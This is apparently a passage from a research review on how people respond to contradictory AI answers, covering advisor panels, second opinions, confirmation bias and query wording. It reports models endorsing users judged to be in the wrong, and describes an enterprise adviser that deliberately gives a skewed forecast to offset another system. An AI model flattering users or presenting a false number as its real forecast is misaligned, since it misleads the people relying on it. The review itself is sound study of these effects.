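Outside an experiment, many users may never think to ask the same question twice. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people about Microsoft's Copilot. The interviewees thought rewording a question would change the answer, but commonly believed that asking the same question later would give the same response as long as Copilot's sources had not changed. Someone who believes this has little reason to repeat a question, and may blame their own wording for a contradiction that is due to chance.

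### Do users keep the answer they started with?

An experiment that answers this question has to record what people believe and then show them contradictory answers. Recchia and colleagues came close to doing this. Their participants gave a probability for each answer before using the model and again afterwards, and half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

Reading both arguments weakened the model's influence. Without them, participants multiplied their odds on the model's direct answer by about five on average, enough to move someone from 50% to 83% confidence in that answer. With them, the factor was about three, which would move the same person to 74%. Participants who had read both arguments did better when the model's direct answer was wrong, but were not significantly more accurate overall.

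This still doesn't show whether people sided with the argument that matched their first answer, because the researchers measured movement toward the model's answer. Most participants also can't have had strong beliefs, since only 55% of their first answers were right, barely better than chance. They had been told to expect an argument for each side, which gave them less reason to see the disagreement as a fault in the model.

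Experiments from 2026 examine prior beliefs more closely, but they vary whether the AI agrees with the user, not whether it agrees with itself. *What's the Difference?* (2026), for example, concerns AI advice that confirms or contradicts a user's own diagnosis of their symptoms. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the belief. They left it unchanged in 78.6% of cases. The 32 people who never changed a belief were more confident in their first estimates than the others and thought the AI was less accurate.

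By contrast, nearly all of Lee and colleagues' participants switched when the passages agreed. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the 78.6% includes cases in which the AI gave people no reason to change their minds. But confidence probably explains part of the difference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also suggests that confidence matters. As people learned how reliable an AI adviser was, the share of those who disagreed with it but were persuaded rose from 80% to 95% for a helpful adviser and fell from 77% to 54% for one with a mixed record. For an unhelpful adviser, the share had fallen to 35%, but it was 61% on a final question, probably because participants were less sure of their own answers there.

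If confidence matters this much, people with firm beliefs may treat contradictory answers quite differently from people who are guessing. One participant in Swoopes and colleagues' study, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted the model more when it gave several answers because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". This does little harm on questions of taste, but a user who did the same with medical advice could use a contradiction to justify believing whatever they liked.

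The evidence is best for two simple strategies, going with the majority and favouring the first answer. People also check further when they can, but often keep the same answer. Explanations make a single answer more persuasive, but only participants' own comments suggest that people use them to choose between contradictory answers. The evidence that people choose whichever answer fits their prior belief also comes mostly from a handful of comments. A proper test would take people who are already fairly sure of something, show them one AI answer for it and one against it, varying which comes first, and measure whether they become more confident.

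## What do users do when several AI systems disagree?

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another. If ChatGPT and Claude give different dates for Tesla's first car, the user can blame one and keep trusting the other, which is harder when a single chatbot contradicts itself. The second chatbot's answer also adds evidence, though less than it seems to, because different models make many of the same errors.

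### Panels of AI advisors

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how 348 online workers used advice from several AIs. Each worker judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: predicting whether an American in 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a Florida defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each case, they read a short profile, answered, read the AIs' predictions one after another, and answered again.

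The advisors were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation for each prediction. The researchers picked trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average, so each advisor was slightly more accurate than the average participant.

In the main experiment, 260 people had one, three or five advisors. People with three advisors were more accurate than people with one on two of the tasks. On income, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisors and 70.6% with one, and on dating, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisors made no clear difference on reoffending, and five advisors were not clearly better than one on any task. The other 88 people had three advisors with human names, faces and a chatty tone, which changed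 neither their accuracy nor how often they switched.

These gains are small compared with what a panel could offer. A majority vote of three independent advisors, each right 70% of the time, would be right 78% of the time, and a vote of five, 84%. But the trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they were not independent, and some of the shortfall was probably not the participants' fault.

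Participants deferred to the advisors much more when all three agreed. On the income task, people who first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 84% of the time when the advisors were unanimous and 44% of the time when they split. When the majority was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% of the time against a split one.

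### Was staying put a mistake?

A participant who keeps an answer against two advisors out of three may look stubborn. Whether this is a mistake depends on how often the two are right. We can calculate this by assuming that participants have a 64% chance of being right on every case, that each advisor has a 70% chance whichever answer is true, and that all their errors are independent. The odds that the participant is right start at 0.64/0.36. In a two-one split against the participant, two of the advisors cancel out, as in the wine example, and the third multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, which leaves

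$$\frac{0.64}{0.36} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.76$$

At these odds, the participant is right 43% of the time and the majority 57%. Only the margin matters, so a three-two split against the participant, or a single advisor who disagrees, gives the same 57%. The table compares this benchmark with how often people switched.

| Advisors against and for the participant | Majority right, if errors are independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
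|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 57% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 against 1 | 57% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 against 2 | 57% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 against 0 | 88% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 against 1 | 88% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 against 0 | 97% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

At 57%, the majority is only slightly more likely to be right than the participant. Someone who is more than 70% sure of an answer should keep it when two of the three advisors disagree, and participants must have found some cases easier than others, so keeping an answer about half the time is not obviously a bias. When all three advisors disagree, however, a participant would need to be about 93% sure to justify keeping the answer.

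When facing a split panel of three, participants kept their right answers only slightly more often than their wrong ones. They kept 60% of their right answers and 54% of their wrong ones on the income task, 75% and 69% on the reoffending task, and 65% and 63% on the dating task. The gaps would have been much larger if participants had kept their answers only when they had good reason to.

The assumptions behind the 57% are also too simple, since some cases are hard for everyone. Tsuchiya and Baba's reported averages allow a rough check. On the income task, people who disagreed with the majority of a split panel ended up right 51% of the time. They adopted the majority's answer in 46% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 60% of the cases where it was wrong. If $q$ is the share of these cases in which the majority was right, then $0.46q + 0.60(1-q) = 0.51$, so $q$ is about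 64%. The same calculation gives 64% for reoffending and 61% for dating. These estimates use rounded averages across participants, so they could be off by several points.

The majority of a split panel was thus probably right a little more often than the independent benchmark suggests, perhaps because participants did worse than usual on the cases that divided the advisors. Participants would have been right in 61% to 64% of these cases if they had always followed the majority, but they were right in only 47% to 51%, so they did give their own answers too much weight. They had little chance to learn how good the advisors were, because only three practice cases revealed the right answer. Motivated reasoning is an unlikely cause, because few participants would have cared whether a stranger earned $50,000 in 1994. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that people also overvalue their own estimates when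 the advice comes from other people.

When panels were unanimous, participants had the opposite problem, at least on the income task. They switched 84% of the time when a unanimous panel contradicted them, but the calculation suggests that such panels were right only about half the time, far below the 88% expected from independent advisors. On the other two tasks, these panels seem to have been right at least 80% of the time, although rounding makes those estimates less reliable, and participants switched too little. Participants could not tell which panels agreed because their advisors shared an error.

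People also departed from the benchmark in the top three rows of the table, where the evidence should be equally strong. On every task, they switched less often to a two-one majority than to a single advisor, and least often to a three-two majority. Shared errors could justify some of this, because a split suggests that the advisors are unreliable on that case. The difference could also partly reflect who was in each group, since the groups were made up of different people and switching rates varied widely between individuals. But participants may have disregarded panels that were nearly evenly divided. Their accuracy improved after two-one and four-one splits on all three tasks, but did not improve after three-two splits on any.

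When a panel of three advisors split, participants' average confidence fell slightly on all three tasks, for instance from 3.47 to 3.26 on income, on a scale from 0 to 6. It rose when the panel was unanimous. This suggests that people did not usually use a split to justify what they already believed. Every split included at least one advisor who agreed with them, so their confidence should have risen if they had counted only that advisor. Some people may still have grown more confident, because the averages combine splits for and against the participant.

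People may switch answers without being convinced. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) distinguish compliance, going along with a group, from conversion, a change of belief. Comments from Tsuchiya and Baba's participants suggest that both occurred. Some took the majority as a sign of which answer was correct, while one said, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along". Participants who felt more pressure from the advisors switched more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, the reoffending task with five advisors.

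### Second opinions

Outside experiments, people rarely consult a panel of AI systems. More often, they get one AI answer and then see a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) examines this second situation in three experiments with a total of 1,280 people. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. They did not answer before seeing the advice, so the results can't show how often it changed their minds.

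In the first experiment, some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a second opinion on every review, taken from one of three groups of online workers who had judged the same reviews earlier. The groups agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% and 30% of the time. Second opinions from each group reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance. Those from the group that agreed most often reduced overreliance by about 12 percentage points and increased underreliance by about 6.

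The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over 20 reviews, a participant shown second opinions would avoid about 0.6 errors on the five that the AI got wrong and make about 0.9 new ones on the other 15. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in overall accuracy. If the two effects stayed the same size, a constant second opinion would help only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. If the AI was right 95% of the time, the second opinion would lower accuracy by about five points.

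These second opinions were poor, and better ones might do less damage. Judging by how often they agreed with the AI, the three groups were right on about 72%, 52% and 42% of the reviews. When the best group disagreed with the AI, the AI was still right 57% of the time. The worst group disagreed with 69% of the AI's right answers and 73% of its wrong ones, so its disagreement was almost no evidence that the AI was wrong. Yet participants who saw this group's opinions relied on the AI least, and were more confident in their correct answers than people who saw no second opinion.

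To test whether the source mattered, Lu and colleagues told some participants in the second experiment that the second opinions came from another AI model, although they were the same workers' judgements. Overall, the label made no significant difference. But one of the worst results came from the condition most like consulting two similar chatbots, in which the supposed second AI usually agreed with the first. Underreliance rose, overreliance did not fall significantly, and participants were less accurate than those who saw only one AI answer.

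In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button, and just over a third of them ever did. Across everyone who had the button, underreliance still rose, and overreliance did not fall significantly. Results were better for the 31 people who asked at least once and whose second opinions came from the group that agreed with the AI most often. Lu and colleagues matched them with similar people who had no button. The 31 followed the AI on 47% of the reviews it got wrong, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject its right answers significantly more often. The 44 people who asked and got opinions from the worst group did reject more of its right answers.

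The 31 participants requested a second opinion only slightly more often on reviews the AI got wrong (51%) than on those it got right (47%). This gives little support to the idea that letting people ask might work because they ask when they have doubts. People who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful to begin with, which matching on age, education and similar traits cannot rule out.

A more basic weakness of all three experiments is that most participants can't have read the reviews properly. Half the participants in the first experiment finished in less than three minutes, although the reviews came to more than 5,600 words, and participants in the other two were almost as quick. The results may describe people who skim and look for a shortcut better than people who try to work out which adviser is right. Many chatbot users probably do skim, but someone with a medical or legal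 problem has more reason to read carefully.

### Compromising between two numbers

People who get conflicting numerical answers can compromise instead of choosing a side, as a yes-or-no question would force them to do. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an online game in which 69 people on a university course played city managers. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw advice, and revised their forecasts. Some of the advice was labelled as coming from an "enterprise AI" run by the city and some from an outside "personal AI", but the researchers had fixed all the numbers beforehand.

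When players saw advice from both systems, their final forecasts were best described as a weighted average of their own first forecast (0.35), the enterprise AI's forecast (0.37) and the personal AI's forecast (0.28). Someone who first guessed 400 and then saw 500 from the enterprise AI and 600 from the personal AI would end up at about 493. Each weight is close to a third, so players neither ignored the conflict nor chose the number nearer their own.

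Averaging makes sense for forecasts because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It works badly when the answers conflict for a specific reason. If one chatbot dates Tesla's first car to 2006 and another to 2008, a user gains nothing by settling on 2007, because the car was unveiled in 2006 and first delivered in 2008.

Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an adviser that exploits this averaging. If the true number is 500 and the personal AI will give 600, the enterprise AI can give 400, so that anyone who weights the two equally lands on 500. When they tried this without telling the players, the average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 for unadjusted advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some error remained because players kept part of their own forecast and did not weight the two systems equally.

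Even if this method worked reliably, a user who consulted only the enterprise AI would get a deliberately wrong number. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, no single piece of advice suits both kinds of user when the adviser does not know who will seek a second opinion. The method would also break the honesty rules described earlier, because the system would present a false number as its real forecast. And it would create a contradiction between AI systems that neither the user nor the other system could explain.

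### Who cross-checks in practice?

Many people never compare systems. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, by people who had used AI advice on real legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority had compared answers from several models, and some had asked other Reddit users to check the advice before acting on it. Most mentioned no checking, though some of them may have checked without saying so. Owens and colleagues argue that people often acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

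People who compare models treat agreement as confirmation. In law this gives limited protection against error, because models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer, as they did in the test on Colombian law. Posting the advice for others to read at least brings in people whose errors are less likely to match the model's.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers instead of relying on what they chose to mention. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, half of which were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a web search, or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

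Some participants checked every answer, partly because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never checked. Whether they checked depended more on what they already thought of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, than on the answer itself. Some checked with other AI sources and others used ordinary web pages. They almost never followed the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

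People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but those who visited more ordinary web pages were not. This does not establish that a second chatbot is a better check than a web search. Yazan and colleagues wrote questions on topics where web sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a quick search could turn up the same mistake. Their "AI sources" also included the AI summaries that search engines show. Participants chose where to look, so the more accurate ones may have differed in other ways. In the small study of ChatGPT users described earlier, checking sources did help people catch errors.

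Whether people check also depends on how much effort it takes. In part of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They got the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Many of the failures with longer codes came from players who tried but ran out of time. The longer codes also always came later in the game, so fatigue may have contributed.

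Effort affected some players more than others, though. Of the 69 players, 20 never obtained the optional advice in ten rounds, and three obtained it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 players obtained it neither time, 12 once and 29 both times. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it in each round, about 34 would have done so exactly once. When a system leaves users to discover contradictions, the people who find them will therefore mostly be those who already check.

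## Do people favour answers that agree with them?

A user who gets contradictory answers can favour the one that suits them by asking no further once they get it, reading it less critically than an unwelcome one, or later remembering only that one. Frimer (2017) similarly divides confirmation bias into choosing what to read, interpreting it and remembering it. Psychologists have studied choosing and interpreting for decades, mostly with articles and arguments written by people. Similar experiments with AI are recent.

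### Choosing what to read

Selective exposure means choosing information that agrees with one's view over information that does not. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then pick what to read from a list in which half the titles support that opinion or decision and half oppose it. In 1961, for example, Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then let them choose between speeches for each side, and most chose the one they agreed with.

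Other experiments did not find that people prefer information that agrees with them. Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 reports in 1965 and concluded that laboratory experiments were as likely to contradict the idea as to support it. They thought people mostly come across agreeable information because their surroundings are full of it. Two reviews in the mid-1980s found more support for the preference, but only under some conditions, such as when people feel committed to their view.

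Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 studies from 67 reports, with just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.39. For studies in which people had to choose one item or the other, Hart and colleagues calculated d by dividing the logarithm of the odds by 1.81. Working backwards gives the share $p$ of people who would choose the agreeable item:

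$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{1.81 \times 0.36} \approx 1.92$$

This makes $p$ about 66%, so roughly one person in three would choose the opposing item. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side "one out of three times, or close to that".

The preference varies with the circumstances. The table applies the same conversion to some of Hart and colleagues' comparisons.

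| Condition | d | Share choosing the agreeable item |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
| Issue tied to the person's values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not tied to the person's values | 0.24 | 61% |
| Low confidence in own view | 0.45 | 69% |
| High confidence in own view | 0.23 | 60% |
| Low-quality information | 0.00 | 50% |
| Opposing information more useful | −0.39 | 33% |

Hart and colleagues judged the quality of information by its source. For a financial decision, for instance, they classed information from a professor of economics as high quality and information from a 15-year-old as low. People had no preference for information that agreed with them when the sources were poor, perhaps because a poor source's views are neither very comforting nor very threatening. If the same is true of AI, users who take a chatbot seriously have more reason to avoid its unwelcome answers than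 users who don't.

People preferred opposing information when it was more useful to them, as it is to someone preparing for a debate, but only 11 of the 300 groups of participants were in that position. People whose decision could win them a prize or affect their health preferred agreeable information at least as much as people with nothing to gain or lose. These results give little reason to expect that users will look for opposing answers just because a mistake would be serious, although Albarracín points out that buyers who love a house still have it inspected.

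Hart and colleagues found that less confident people had a stronger preference for views that matched their own. They reason that people avoid a challenge when they doubt they can answer it. This result is shaky, because it was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed the true effect to differ between studies, and in two experiments by Brechan the more confident participants had a much stronger preference.

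Results varied widely around the average. One group of smokers scored 3.32, while participants in another experiment who favoured convicting a defendant scored −1.00, a strong preference for the opposing side. Together, the nine conditions that Hart and colleagues analysed explained only about 20% of the variation between groups. Most participants were university students, and about half of the results date from 1981 or earlier.

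### Judging what they have read

These experiments measured what people chose to read, so they can't show how someone judges two answers that are already on the screen. Lord, Ross and Lepper's death-penalty experiment, described earlier, comes closer, because everyone read two studies with opposite results. Participants preferred the study that supported their own side, which Edwards and Smith (1996) call the prior belief effect. Lord and colleagues attributed this to a tendency to accept arguments we agree with at face value and scrutinize those we disagree with.

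Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same pattern in two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also objected to opposing arguments but accepted supporting ones uncritically.

MacCoun found less support for the idea that mixed evidence also drives the two sides further apart, and newer experiments on opposing information have had inconsistent results. So a user who reads two contradictory answers will probably think the one they agree with is better, but will not necessarily become more confident in it.

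In 1992, Ditto and Lopez measured scrutiny by timing how long people took to accept a test result. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that a strip of test paper would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put saliva on the strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who took this as bad news waited much longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

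Ditto and Lopez also had participants judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards with damning information about him, stopping when they had reached a firm conclusion. Participants who liked the student turned over more cards before stopping than those who disliked him.

Someone who keeps asking a chatbot the same question is behaving much like the people who stared at the strip. If the chatbot's answers vary, asking again can produce the answer they want, whereas staring longer at the strip never could.

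Kunda (1990) argues in *The case for motivated reasoning* that people who want to reach a particular conclusion use the beliefs and strategies most likely to lead to it, but reach it only if they can justify it. A chatbot that contradicts itself makes the conclusion easier to justify, because the user can point to whichever answer supports it.

Some of these findings may not involve wishes. Kunda notes that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the evidence for motivated reasoning without reference to motives. Most people expect to be healthy, so a bad result on the strip would have been surprising as well as unwelcome, and it is reasonable to check a surprising result. *Miserable But Validated* separated belief from wish by offering people negative articles that confirmed their beliefs and positive ones that contradicted them. Participants generally leaned towards the confirming articles. A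 user may therefore favour an answer that fits their beliefs even if they wish it were false.

### When a chatbot agrees

In an experiment with 482 people, Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's opinion affects people's confidence in a personal choice. Agreement raised confidence, but disagreement did not significantly lower it. Instead, participants thought worse of the AI when it disagreed.

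Taken at face value, this means people could expect asking to raise their confidence on average, which is another case of predictable drift that violates Bayes' rule. But a drop in confidence too small to be statistically significant may still be real, and even a modest one could remove the drift.

Chatbots also agree with users easily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. Daniel (2026), in *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict*, describes one writer who had left rubbish in a park with no bins. The forum disapproved, but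 AI models responded that this was perfectly reasonable. The 11 models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which are now old, so current models may endorse users more or less often.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or critical chatbot. The table compares participants who got endorsement with those who got criticism.

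| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human adviser | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic experiment, but the 25% difference there still amounts to about one point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

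In the live chat and the experiment on tone, people who received endorsement also trusted the AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that users prefer sycophantic models, but each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between an AI that agreed with them and one that did not.

The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often read neutral replies as endorsement. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Atamer and colleagues' results suggest that endorsement has the larger effect, at least for personal choices.

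In the experiment that varied the adviser, an AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants believed a person had written theirs. That half trusted the replies more, but endorsement changed both groups' judgements by about the same amount. Endorsement had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Many described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models merely echoed their views. A user who thinks this way would count the agreeable one of two contradictory answers as independent support, although it may only reflect how they described the situation.

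### When a chatbot disagrees

Other experiments have found that people readily give up their views when an AI opposes them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. Participants rated each one on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. The AI was always right about the facts, though participants did not know this. On opinions, it supported their first answer half the time and opposed it the rest.

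Agreement with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0% on facts and from 50.0% to 65.2% on opinions. In 21.0% of all responses, participants switched from opposing the AI's position to sharing it. This figure understates the AI's influence because the total includes responses where the AI agreed with the participant from the start. The AI opposed about 43% of first answers, so participants switched in roughly 48% of the cases where they could have.

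Participants moved towards the AI's position about 69% of the time when it opposed them, either by switching or by becoming less sure. When it supported them, they became surer about 51% of the time. If people were simply drawn to agreement, the supporting AI should have moved them more. Part of the gap arises because someone who is already close to certain has little room to become surer.

The design probably made people look more persuadable than they are. Participants could not leave the slider at 50%, so those who had no idea had to pick a side, and a move from 49% to 51% counted as a switch. Wu and colleagues chose factual claims that were not common knowledge and excluded ten people who scored below 50% on them, some of whom may have stubbornly ignored a correct AI. Nearly all participants reported at least moderate trust in AI.

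In 19.3% of responses, participants moved away from the AI's position. Some of this apparent backlash against being contradicted came from misreading, because participants mistook which side the AI was on about 10% of the time. When Wu and colleagues instead used the position that participants thought the AI had taken, the share fell to 12.2%.

People may be more receptive to opposing views from an AI than from a person. Four preregistered studies, with 2,061 participants in total, found this for messages on potentially polarizing issues. Participants thought the AI was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than a human source. There was also preliminary evidence that opposing messages from an AI changed attitudes more and reduced hostility towards the other side.

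These studies compared AI with human sources, so they don't show that people like opposing messages from an AI as much as ones they agree with. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants trusted advice more when they thought a person had written it. But people may reasonably want different things from an adviser on a polarizing issue and an adviser on a quarrel with a friend. They may worry that a human source has an agenda on the issue, and doubt that an AI understands what happened in the quarrel.

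### What could explain the difference

One likely explanation is the type of question. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a net 46% of people's initial disagreements with the AI turned into agreement on facts, but only 30% did on opinions. These figures are the rise in agreement divided by the share of first answers that the AI opposed. The AI was always right about the facts, which may have made it more convincing. The opinions were statements by strangers on an online forum, so many participants may not have been very attached to their answers.

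People have more information about their own lives than a chatbot does. Someone choosing between two jobs knows which one they would enjoy, so an AI's disagreement is limited evidence that they are wrong. Ignoring it is less clearly a bias than ignoring a correction to a date. But this does not explain why the same AI's agreement should make them more confident, since it has no more information when it agrees.

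Strength of belief matters too. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants who started with stronger beliefs switched less often and changed their views less. *Sensemaking and AI* (Di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) reports three experiments on how people react to AI suggestions they can't easily explain. According to IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary from di Prisco's business school, people whose expectations had been met tended to dismiss a contradictory suggestion as a malfunction, but people reacted differently when events had already surprised them. Holding on to a strong belief can be rational. But because strength of belief matters, results from obscure factual questions are weak evidence of how users treat answers on subjects they feel sure about.

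The quality of the arguments could matter as well. Detailed responses with several facts, statistics and sources made Wu and colleagues' participants more likely to switch. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people discussed a false or unsupported belief with GPT-4o for five minutes or five rounds. They believed they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson, and became less certain of the belief in all three cases. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a similar result for conspiracy theories. If the supposed source makes so little difference, the arguments probably explain most of the change in belief.

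However, conversations with GPT-4o did not reduce certainty about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, so arguments may not be enough to change beliefs tied to politics. Similarly, in Hart and colleagues' analysis, people avoided opposing information more when the issue involved their values.

Cheng and colleagues' participants may simply have lacked the opposing arguments. In an exploratory analysis, endorsing replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective. A second, contradictory answer could supply what the first left out, if the user reads it.

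### From one opposing answer to two

These AI experiments are only indirect evidence about how people choose between two AI answers, because each participant saw the AI take one position on each question. To reject a single answer that contradicts their belief, a person has to decide that the AI is wrong. If the AI also gives an answer that agrees with them, they can keep both their belief and their trust in the AI by treating only the opposing answer as a mistake.

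The experiments also suggest different outcomes when people see one agreeing and one disagreeing answer. If people simply added up the effects that Atamer and colleagues found, they would become surer of their choice, because only the agreement would affect their confidence. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the disagreeing answer would have the stronger effect, leaving people less sure. People may not add up the two answers at all. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, average confidence fell slightly when a panel of three AI advisors split.

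Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, come closer to a direct test. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, the advisers' replies might be:

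- **Same decision, same reasons:** keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children.
- **Same decision, different reasons:** keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- **Opposite decision, same reasons:** take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for your children in the long run.

Participants then chose which adviser they would rather ask. The one that recommended the opposite decision for reasons they shared received 40% of the choices, and the other two about 30% each. If people mainly wanted an AI to endorse their decision, this adviser should have come last.

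Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, though, and did not ask what they would do, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposing advice. That reply was also the only one of the three to recommend its decision, so people may have picked it for its novelty. Choosing whom to ask also doesn't show whom a person believes, since they might consult an opponent to test a decision they don't intend to change.

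The preference for this adviser also weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. Their choices shifted towards the one that shared both their decision and their reasons. As the tasks gave the AI more independence, the share of people who refused all three advisers rose from 12%, when the AI would only be consulted, to 38%, when it would act for them. People may welcome disagreement more from an AI that advises them than from one that acts on their behalf.

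In a 1966 experiment included in Hart and colleagues' analysis, Sears gave participants summations of a case and then let them choose further information. Those who had heard a summation they disagreed with preferred information on their own side (d = 0.53), while those who had heard one they agreed with preferred information on the opposing side (d = −0.40). Participants who had heard two opposing summations showed almost no preference (d = −0.03).

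Across all the studies, hearing only a challenge to their view did not strengthen people's preference for information that agreed with them, so Sears's result may not be typical. If that result does apply to AI, users will look for a welcome answer after receiving only an unwelcome one, but will search more evenly after seeing both.

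## Do users steer AI systems toward the answer they expect?

Users can favour one answer before they have another to compare it with. Someone who hopes he can drink wine with his medicine might ask a chatbot why a glass is fine rather than whether it is. If he doesn't like the reply, he can ask only about exceptions, say the reply is wrong, or start a new chat. Each of these makes him more likely to get the answer he hopes for, even if he doesn't mean to fool himself.

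Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, explains why a question's wording might affect the answer. When a question takes a claim for granted, text that accepts the claim is a likely continuation. Each reply becomes part of the text the model continues from, so an assumption can become entrenched over several turns. Du offers no data, but other researchers have measured how strongly users' questions favor one answer and how far models' answers shift toward it.

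### How beliefs shape searches

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They use "narrow search effect" to describe a pattern in which people word their searches to fit what they already believe, get results that match that wording, and change their beliefs less than they would have after a broader search.

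In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as the health effects of caffeine, then wrote search terms to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral. Between 9% and 34% leaned one way or the other, depending on the topic, and these tended to match the writer's belief.

Leung and Urminsky then tested how the wording of a query affects opinions. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad", and asked for their opinions afterwards. Another 774 people read a ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) reply to one of the same queries. The last two columns of the table show the difference in opinion between people given opposite queries, in standard deviations.

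| Topic | Correlation of belief and search term | Gap after Google | Gap after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 0.13 | 1.08 | unclear |
| Future gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin and society | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

(For caffeine and ChatGPT, the printed figure is 0.1. This is probably a misprint, because a gap that small could not be highly significant, as Leung and Urminsky report, with only about 190 people per topic.)

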